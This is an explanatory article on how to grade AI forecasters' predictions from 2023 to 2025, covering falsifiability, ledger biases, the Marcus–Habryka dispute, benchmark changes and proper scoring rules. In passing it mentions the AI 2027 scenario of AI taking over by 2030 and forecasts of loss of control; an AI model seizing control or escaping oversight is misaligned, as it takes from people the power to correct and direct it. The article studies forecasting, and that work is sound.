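# Track records of AI forecasters, 2023 to 2025: how to score their predictions and what the results show

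## What AI forecasters predict and how they differ

AI forecasters predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what damage it will cause. They include researchers at AI companies and nonprofit institutes, executives, academic critics and hobbyists who enter forecasting contests. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have published many predictions with target dates, some within a year and some as late as 2100. As of December 2026, enough of the short-term predictions have come due to compare them with events.

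Forecasters' estimates of when AI will reach some major level, which they call timelines, differ widely even among people who have studied the subject for years. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, Oliver Habryka asked three of them when AI would be able to do 99% of existing fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, meaning that he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, gave 13 years. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI progress, gave 40.

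### What makes a prediction falsifiable

A prediction is falsifiable if some possible outcome would show it to be false. It needs definite content, a date, and a test that people on both sides would accept. Many published predictions lack one of these. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that there would be "AI that is smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. His guess had a claim and a date but no test, because it left open which abilities counted and who would judge them.

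In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus answered Musk with his own list, which mixes checkable and uncheckable predictions. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Anyone can check this by giving a system the tasks and counting how many it solves. He also predicted that "reasoning flubs" would persist in generative AI. That prediction could hardly have failed, because one bad answer from one chatbot is enough to make it true.

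When a forecaster doesn't say how to test a prediction, someone else sometimes does so later. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* offers a definition of the term under which the prediction could fail, and gives it around a 6% chance of coming true. But Anthropic might not accept someone else's definition if its prediction failed under it.

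A prediction resolves when someone settles it, by a stated rule, as true, false or a number. Until then it is open. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include one that resolved, one that stayed open and one that was ambiguous. In January she gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She gave about 20% each to an AI organising a wedding for 100 guests and to one writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. She checked the forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad, so that forecast resolved as true. She knew of no AI-planned wedding, so that one stayed open until 31 December. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that the agents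 could not explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. She called the paper forecast ambiguous, but said AI had beaten it in spirit.

### Capability, deployment and harm

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Among other things, they forecast the best score any AI would reach on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. The median forecast was 40%, and Epoch AI reported an actual best score of 40.7%.

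A deployment forecast concerns how people will use or sell AI, as measured by revenue, adoption or jobs changed. The same respondents estimated the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median estimate was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. As a group, they were almost exact about mathematics problems but underestimated revenue by nearly half, which is reason enough to treat the two kinds of forecast separately.

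A harm forecast concerns damage done by or with AI, or AI gaining a dangerous ability. In December 2022 Marcus predicted in *Wired* that the first death connected with a chatbot would occur in 2023, as he later recalled in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*. Within months a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot. His widow held it partly responsible. Marcus wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause and that the man was already vulnerable. The prediction came true if the death only had to be connected with a chatbot, but whether the chatbot caused it is still disputed.

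Harm forecasts tend to need this kind of judgement, whereas a benchmark score can usually be checked against a published result. They can also become impossible to score if the measure they depend on is dropped. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people from medium to high. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question ended without an answer.

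### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many capability forecasts are about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI models with each other and over time. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. OSWorld has 361 computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. On both, the score is the percentage of tasks the model completes. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the starting code the model is given and 1 is that of a strong human solution. A model that beats the human solution scores above 1.

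Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near the maximum. Cotra told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that each generation of benchmarks levels off this way and is replaced by a harder one. She added that even perfect scores on every benchmark available at the time would not convince her that a model could threaten the world. Benchmark tasks also differ from real economic work. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel jobs and millions of lines of code.

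METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which has no maximum score. Its staff estimate how long human experts need for each of a range of software tasks, run an AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. In January 2026 Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gave the longest reported figure as 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By METR's estimate, that model would succeed at about half of the programming tasks that take someone new to the project about five hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

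The measure can still reach a limit, because METR needs tasks long enough to make a strong model fail. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she noted that METR would have to build new tasks to measure even that accurately. Within two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

### How fast, and how dangerous

The words "worried" and "sceptical" conflate two questions: how fast AI will improve, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. From here on, a worried forecaster is someone who assigns a substantial probability to catastrophe, however fast they expect AI to improve. A risk sceptic assigns catastrophe a very low probability. A capability sceptic expects current AI methods to improve slowly or stall, and may hold any view of the risks.

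In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people chosen for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse without recovery) at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Yet the two groups gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

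The two groups disagreed, though, about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. How fast AI will change the world and how dangerous it will be are separate questions, but a person's answer to one is a fair clue to the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit behind Wiblin's podcast, Cotra described "a very strong correlation" between how much people expect AI to accelerate science and industry and how much they fear the outcome. That is her impression from years of talking to people about it, and data from the 2023 experiment can't be used to test it, because the institute chose participants for their disagreement about risk.

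Kokotajlo expects powerful AI soon and is worried about it. In 2023 his median forecast was four years, the shortest of the three. In 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches human level in 2027 and takes over by 2030. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that nobody has worked out how to specify the values of such systems.

Cotra's views are close to his, but her timeline is somewhat longer. In October 2025 she expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task to arrive in the early 2030s. According to an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, her main subject is how likely powerful AI systems are to become misaligned, that is, to pursue goals at odds with human ones. She described herself as fairly optimistic about using early powerful systems to keep later ones under control, but warned that the time available for this might be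 a year or less.

Marcus is sceptical of AI's capabilities but warns of its harms. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he wrote that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, have little to do with human-level AI. In the near term he feared "Mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely used and has access to other software, especially in the hands of criminals. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that he told an interviewer he was not personally that concerned about extinction, "at least for now". He also wrote that nobody knows the probability of disaster, but that it is not zero.

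Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for most of this period, doubted predictions of rapid AI progress and warnings about its dangers. In 2024 he called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S.", according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. He does think human-level AI is possible, but by a route other than language models, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he still called the language-model approach essentially a dead end. His position is hard to score because it has no date. Reaching human-level AI through language models would prove him wrong, but he gives no year by which he could be judged right.

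Erdil is harder to place, because he can accept rapid benchmark progress and still hold a long timeline. Epoch AI traces his disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, to how well benchmark scores indicate that human-level AI is close. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) used revenue instead. He estimated that fully automating remote work would correspond to revenue of roughly $20 trillion a year. Extrapolating the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue growth to that level gave 7 to 8 years. He then assumed that growth would slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and arrived at a median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within 10. That median was half his 2023 estimate, and he remarked that most people in the world would find it aggressive. The essay gives his view only on speed, with no probability of catastrophe.

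Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods far more slowly than laboratories invent them. They worry more about accidents, misuse and inequality than about losing control to superhuman machines, a risk they regard as speculative. In October 2025 the newsletter Understanding AI used the history of the electric motor to defend a similar view of the pace of change. Motors were on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign plants in which one steam-driven shaft powered every machine. A forecaster who holds this view can expect AI to score high on benchmarks and still be deployed slowly.

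All these placements need dates because forecasters change their views. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that two months later, Karpathy tried some new coding agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### Why 2023 to 2025

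Predictions from these three years are well suited to checking because many people wrote them down with dates and most of the short-run ones have resolved. Marcus published yearly lists, and AI Digest recorded hundreds of individual forecasts on identical questions. *AI 2027* was deliberately filled with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and its claims about 2025 can now be checked. Forecasts for the end of 2026 still have some weeks to run.

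Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet. The date Musk forecast has passed, however, and in January 2026 Cotra still gave only a 5% chance that AI able to outdo the top human expert in every field would exist by the end of that year. The three medians in the 2023 debate were 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil. Even a missed median would be only weak evidence against a forecaster, who gave a 50% chance to a later date. Forecasters also revise such estimates long before the outcome is known, and a revision shows that their beliefs changed but not whether they were right. In early 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028.

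Forecasts of catastrophe are even further from being settled, and a year without a catastrophe reveals little about which forecasters are more accurate. In her January 2026 list, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of that year. If none occurs, she will have given the correct outcome a 99.5% chance, barely less than a risk sceptic who put the danger at zero.

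## Collecting predictions and judging whether they came true

A track record depends on which predictions someone collected and who judged them, as well as on the forecaster. Marcus considered all seven of his main predictions for 2024 about right, while another reader gave the same list 3.25 out of 7. Most of that gap comes from wording that nobody had pinned down in advance. A grader can avoid many such disputes by working in this order:

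1. Fix the sources and dates before reading anything. Two people who follow the rule "every post on this blog in 2024" will get much the same list. Two people looking for "the most important predictions" won't.
2. Take every prediction that qualifies, however impressive or foolish it looks now.
3. Copy the exact words, the date and the stated confidence. "Could well happen" isn't a probability, and the grader shouldn't turn it into one.
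4. Write the resolution rule before looking at the outcome. The rule names a data source, a threshold and a deadline, and says what to do if the source disappears.
5. Have at least two people judge separately, and publish how often they disagreed.

The people behind five public records of AI predictions each skipped at least one of these steps, with different effects on the results.

### Which predictions enter the record

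The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the cleanest rule for which predictions to count. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months. The writers never edit the wording after publication, and they grade every prediction in the following edition, so they can't drop one that is going badly. They have graded 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses.

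The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and the "partial" grade gives it some leeway. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The overall score is 48% if partials get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The range can be much wider for a single year. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so that year's score could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The report gives a reason for each verdict and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

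A prediction that comes true after its deadline still counts as a miss. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and didn't change it, although chips were central to export controls by 2022. This seems right, because a prediction with no deadline can never be marked wrong.

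The mix of subjects also affects the overall score. In the 2018 to 2024 editions, with half credit for partly correct predictions, those about the AI industry scored 75%, while those about investment and about geopolitics scored 38% each. A forecaster who wrote mostly about the industry would therefore look better than an equally skilled one who wrote mostly about investment.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". In mid-August 2026 it held 12 predictions. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the correct prediction, a bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Sam Altman,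 OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

A success rate of one in five reveals little about AI forecasters in general, because predictions often get attention for being extreme. The rate is also sensitive to single results, since a sixth settled prediction that came true would have raised it to one in three. Predictions can also disappear from the list. On 4 September the AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 predictions, one fewer than three weeks earlier, with the same five settled. Anyone who removes an entry should note what it was and why it was removed, so that readers can tell a correction from a convenient deletion.

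The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only predictions that are still open or have been falsified, so it leaves out any that came true. It lists two failed predictions by Yudkowsky, including a 2001 guess that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020. He would seem a hopeless forecaster to someone who read only the archive and the best of the group to someone who read only the AI Forecast Ledger, so neither list is useful for estimating his accuracy.

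### Predictions and other claims

A grader can avoid cherry-picking by collecting all of a forecaster's testable claims. The GitHub user davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was more right than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and he did best on specific technical faults.

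But many of the 2,218 claims aren't predictions. In an online discussion of the dataset, which the site frontpage reproduces, readers picked out some of these that Claude had marked as supported. One, from February 2023, was that driver-assistance systems were nowhere close to handling real-world complexity, and another was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Getting these right is evidence that Marcus describes AI's faults accurately, which is a different skill from predicting what AI will do next.

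The AI Prophecy Index (2025) has the same problem on a smaller scale. It tracks 56 predictions by Cotra, the policy researcher Carl Shulman and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One entry is that no major AI laboratory has committed to devoting a stated share of its computing power or labour to alignment work during the period when AI takes over AI research. The index marks this as holding, but the claim was about the laboratories' commitments at the time it was made, not about what they would do later. A claim isn't a prediction if a well-informed reader could have settled it on the day it was published.

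Counting claims one by one is also a problem because people repeat themselves. frontpage lists some of the dataset's results by subject. Of 120 claims about hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact), 57% were judged supported. Of 63 claims that AI is a financial bubble, 41% were judged contradicted. davegoldblatt argued in the discussion that such distributions are informative even where a single verdict is arguable. That is true up to a point, but 63 posts about one bubble amount to far fewer than 63 separate tests. If AI shares crashed next year, many of those verdicts would change together. It would be better to group the posts by prediction and count each prediction once, with the number of repetitions beside it. The repetitions are of some interest themselves, since davegoldblatt found that Marcus claimed more and more often that deep learning is "hitting a wall",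 even as the evidence against it accumulated.

A forecast with a new date should be a new entry beside the old one, because replacing the old entry could erase a miss. For example, on 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) regards this as the April 2024 forecast quietly postponed by two years. The wording isn't quite the same, so a strict grader would list both, the first as a miss and the second as open.

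Records can also fail to score predictions that underestimated AI progress. The AI Prophecy Index lists Cotra's forecast that AI time horizons will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. She made it in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, well ahead of the pace implied by her January median of 24 hours. The entry mentions the January figure but tracks only the revised one, whereas a fair record would score both.

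The exact date of a forecast matters even within a single survey, because people who answer the same question at different times may start from very different information. Epoch AI notes that several weeks after the AI Digest survey opened, its organisers updated the reference scores they gave respondents. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model had raised the best result on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%.

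### Writing the rule before looking

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton's prediction was about performance. Hospitals could hire more radiologists even if software read scans better than radiologists did, for instance because demand for scans was rising. Hinton may well have been wrong about performance too, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether he was. His advice about training does imply something about jobs, so the fairest treatment would be to record a capability forecast, resolved by comparing diagnoses, and a separate deployment forecast, resolved by counting radiologists.

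The ledger's entry for Hinton dates from June 2026, five years after his deadline. Anyone who writes a grading rule that late already knows what verdict each possible rule would produce. Even a grader acting in good faith, after reading for years about the shortage of radiologists, will naturally think first of judging the prediction by the number of radiologists.

A loose rule can also help a forecaster. Aschenbrenner predicted that large technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index marks this as confirmed because the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together took in more than $270 billion a year. That sum includes ordinary storage and computing, so it doesn't show whether the prediction came true, and the Index acknowledges that the companies don't report AI revenue separately. With a rule written in advance, the grader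 would have had to name a published figure for AI revenue or admit that there wasn't one.

Some graders supply a date that the forecaster never gave. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives this a deadline of 2021 and marks it as falsified. But "near future" could reasonably mean five years or ten. A prediction like this belongs in the record as undated and should not count toward the score.

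The rules for judging old predictions will always have to be written after the fact, when knowing the result can bias them. One remedy is for one person to write the rule, using the forecaster's text and other statements from the same period, and for a second person who didn't help write it to look up the result. This works well for benchmark scores and revenue, which few people know from memory, but poorly for famous outcomes, such as AI not surpassing all humans in 2025, because whoever writes the rule already knows them.

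### Who judges

People who grade their own predictions tend to remember them as meaning what later happened. Opponents tend to interpret them in ways that make them wrong. Outsiders are biased too, but they can disclose their biases, as Dan Luu does in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* before assessing Zitron, a sceptic.

Several recent ledgers use language models as judges, which makes grading thousands of claims inexpensive, but their verdicts are hard to audit. davegoldblatt acknowledged on frontpage that the Claude half of the Marcus dataset contains verdicts without reasoning or sources, and that it is closer to a first draft than a final judgement. No person had verified the verdicts. The ChatGPT half relied on explicit documentation from AI companies, which are unlikely to publish much evidence for a critic's complaints.

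Models also don't reliably agree with each other. *Beyond Benchmarks* had five leading models rate 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking platform, using a five-point scale from true to false. The models failed to agree on 63% of the claims. Some of that disagreement must come from the scale, since five models can easily choose neighbouring points. Still, a verdict from one model is weak evidence when another might well give a different one. A person could check a random 100 of the 2,218 verdicts in a few days, and publishing the error rate would make the rest much more useful.

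Adding a second judge doesn't fix a bad scoring rule. The AI Forecast Ledger had two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its verdict that Hinton's prediction was wrong. Both agreed with the verdict, which was correct under the headcount rule.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions about AI that year. At the end of the year, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released. In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who had hosted the 2023 debate on timelines, graded the same list at Marcus's request. For each prediction, Habryka wrote out the opposite, asked which of the two looked more correct in hindsight, and gave the original prediction a score from 0 to 1.

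| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | 0.8 | Mostly true, though the leading companies stayed the same |
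| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Nobody found one |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Profits were large and went to a few companies |

The scores add up to 3.25. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for 4, but that 5 would be a serious stretch. Three predictions, about the advance, adoption and profits, account for 2.9 of the 3.75 points he took off.

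A score also depends on which predictions are counted. Marcus had published the wording in March, so he couldn't have fitted it to the results. But he chose these seven as his core predictions when he already knew how the year had gone, and the score of seven out of seven leaves out others in the same review that did worse. Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and that he had overstated the case in calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment.

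Marcus predicted no "massive advance" in 2024, and added in brackets "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". If the bracketed words define what he meant, he was right, because OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but if they are only an example, another advance could prove him wrong. Habryka read them as an example and pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He called them the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI had published test results for o3, one of these models, before the year ended, and Habryka saw no reason to wait for its release before counting it.

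Marcus replied that this verdict annoyed him most. He said he had taken a risk by using GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when nearly everyone thought it was imminent, and he got no credit when it failed to appear. Prices on one prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events, support him. In January 2024 they put the chance of GPT-5 arriving within the year at 76%. Habryka's side also has a good argument, that the GPT-5 reading makes the verdict depend on a brand name. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the same technical progress would have counted differently. A score of 0 still seems too harsh for a prediction with two parts, one of which was both risky and right.

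Habryka and Marcus disagreed about what counts as adoption in the prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption". Habryka saw companies everywhere, even in slow-moving industries, rushing to put AI into their products. Marcus replied that many corporations had tried AI, but that a proof of concept isn't adoption, and that surveys had found companies weren't getting the returns they expected. The US Census Bureau's business survey showed AI use growing at an annualised rate of about 78%, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because a technology that most firms don't use can grow that fast for some time. The word "lasting" makes the prediction harder to judge, because nobody can tell in December whether a project begun in June will last. It's also unclear whether Marcus meant that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last.

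On profits, Habryka counted Nvidia, whose earnings exceeded the combined operating costs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition. Marcus has the better case, since the rest of his list is about companies that build models, and his own review leaves out chip makers. But he also wrote in that review that most of the companies involved had lost money, which doesn't fit his prediction of modest profits split seven to ten ways.

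The number of models is the easiest dispute to judge. Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, an imperfect measure of ability, and found more than 20 from over 10 companies. Marcus objected that hardly any such models had existed when he wrote and that people were surprised by his number. Both points may be true, but the count exceeded the upper limit he gave; a prediction of "at least seven" would have been correct.

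Marcus called the exercise uncharitable and motivated reasoning. Another participant in the exchange suggested a kinder explanation. Habryka's circle had expected dozens of GPT-4-level models since mid-2023, so a forecast of 7 to 10 looked timid to them, but it looked bold to the people Marcus talked to. If Marcus gets full marks for GPT-5 and for profits, and Habryka's other scores stand, the total is 5.15. The same seven one-line predictions can therefore be scored at 3.25, 5.15 or 7, even though few of the facts are in dispute.

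### Rewriting two of them

The prediction about a massive advance contains two claims, and each needs its own test:

- OpenAI will not release a model named GPT-5 before 1 January 2025.
- Before 1 January 2025, no developer will publish a score of 80% or more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for any model, released or not.

The first resolves as true. The second resolves as false, because OpenAI reported 87.7% when it announced o3 in December. People with doctorates average about 65%, according to the AI Prophecy Index. The words "released or not" settle whether o3 counts. Marcus might object that a test score can't establish a massive advance, but in March 2024 he would have had to say so, and propose a test he preferred, before knowing the result. The 80% figure reflects hindsight, and the two sides would have had to negotiate it at the time.

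The adoption prediction needs a level, a source and a later date for the word "lasting":

- In the Census Bureau's last business survey of 2024, fewer than 10% of US firms will report using AI to produce goods or services. In the last survey of 2025, the share will be at least as high. If the Bureau changes the question, the last survey with the old wording counts.

Here the level defines "modest" and the second survey defines "lasting". The measure is imperfect, because a firm that is only trying out a chatbot might still answer yes, but Marcus and Habryka would be using the same number. They would also have to wait until the end of 2025 for a full verdict, since "lasting" can't be judged right away. Both rewrites are longer and duller than the originals, which is probably one reason people who write for a large audience seldom make predictions in this form.

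### Predictions that could hardly fail

Habryka's method of writing out a prediction's opposite is a good way to find predictions with little content. Many people expected the opposite of Marcus's "no GPT-5 in 2024", so that prediction had content. But Marcus also predicted, with high confidence, that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout 2025. He would have been wrong only if every such case had ended, which hardly anyone thought possible. A word like "could" can also make a prediction impossible to get wrong. Marcus wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies start to fall, and a rise in valuations wouldn't contradict him.

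Graders shouldn't throw out every prediction that things will stay as they are. Sceptics mostly predict that something won't happen, which can be bold when others expect it to. How bold it is depends on how likely the event seemed to informed people at the time. A grader can look for a market price or survey from the same month, as with the 76% for GPT-5. If there isn't one, the grader can ask a few people with opposing views whether they would have bet against the prediction, ideally without telling them who made it. Predictions that nobody would have bet against should stay in the record but be counted separately, so that they don't inflate the main total.

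Forecasters who try to be interesting have the opposite bias. The State of AI Report mostly predicts unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and notes that a coin flip is therefore the wrong standard for its 48% success rate. A sceptic who got 90% right may have shown less foresight.

### When the measure changes

Even a precise prediction can become hard to judge if the thing it refers to changes before the deadline. This happened to several questions in the AI Digest survey.

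The starting and final scores for the FrontierMath question came from different testers. Respondents were shown a best score of about 25%, which came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI determined the final score of 40.7%, but its own best result for o3 was only 18.7%. The year's progress was therefore about 16 percentage points measured from OpenAI's figure, or 22 measured from Epoch AI's. A forecaster who reasoned from the expected gain rather than the final level could be right by one measure and wrong by the other. Question writers should specify in the rule whose test counts and take the starting value from the same tester.

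The final RE-Bench score was 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1. The forecast may have been as good as this suggests, but the match is partly luck. The score comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. The tasks have different maximum scores, which Epoch AI puts at between 1.25 and 2.53, with an average of 1.82. Depending on which two tasks were left out, the highest possible average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03. Nobody had tested two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

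OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, changed after people had forecast scores on it, so the results came from a different set of tasks. Its maintainers update it continuously. In July 2025 they altered most of the tasks, and they later revised the instructions for another 10%. A further 10% rely on live data from the web, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits the benchmark. Epoch AI also corrected the recorded result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Naming a fixed version of the benchmark in the question would have prevented the problem of changing tasks. To deal with corrected results, a grader can set a date, perhaps three months after the deadline, after which corrections no longer count.

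The persuasion question, to which the median respondent had given a 40% chance of yes, went unscored because OpenAI had dropped the risk category. That was fair, but if it happens often, the remaining questions are no longer a random selection, because a company is more likely to drop a measure that has become awkward or obsolete. Under a different rule, two outside experts could have applied OpenAI's old definition at the end of the year. This would have taken some work, and their verdict would have been open to dispute, but the forecasts would have been scored.

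## Scoring probabilities, ranges and dates

Grading a resolved prediction only as right or wrong ignores the probability the forecaster gave it. If an event happens, someone who gave it 51% and someone who gave it 99% both count as right, though they made very different claims. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. There are several good ones, and they can give quite different impressions of the same two forecasts.

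### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people post forecasts, gives two reference points in a review of its own AI questions. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time.

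The formula looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in 1950. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so her expected score is

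q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero if she states her real belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives her the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one.

A count of hits fails the stricter test. If a forecast counts as a hit when it put more than 50% on what happened, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects 0.7 hits whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%. Exaggerating doesn't change her expected score, so the count doesn't distinguish careful forecasters from reckless ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper.

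Some scoring rules sound fair but reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. For example, a rule might award points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If she says 100% instead, she expects 0.70.

Gneiting and Raftery measured how badly a rule like this can mislead, using 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five weather-model runs, and they tested which width scored best. The five runs were known to be too similar, with actual errors about 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. The best width was between 1.6 and 2.4 times the spread under four proper rules, but only 0.05 times the spread under the points rule. A grader using the points rule would therefore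 have preferred forecasts with almost no uncertainty.

### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln p if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it didn't

A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0, so closer to zero is better. A forecast of 50% always scores −0.69. This rule is strictly proper too. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q.

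The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and her average stays at minus infinity however good her later forecasts are.

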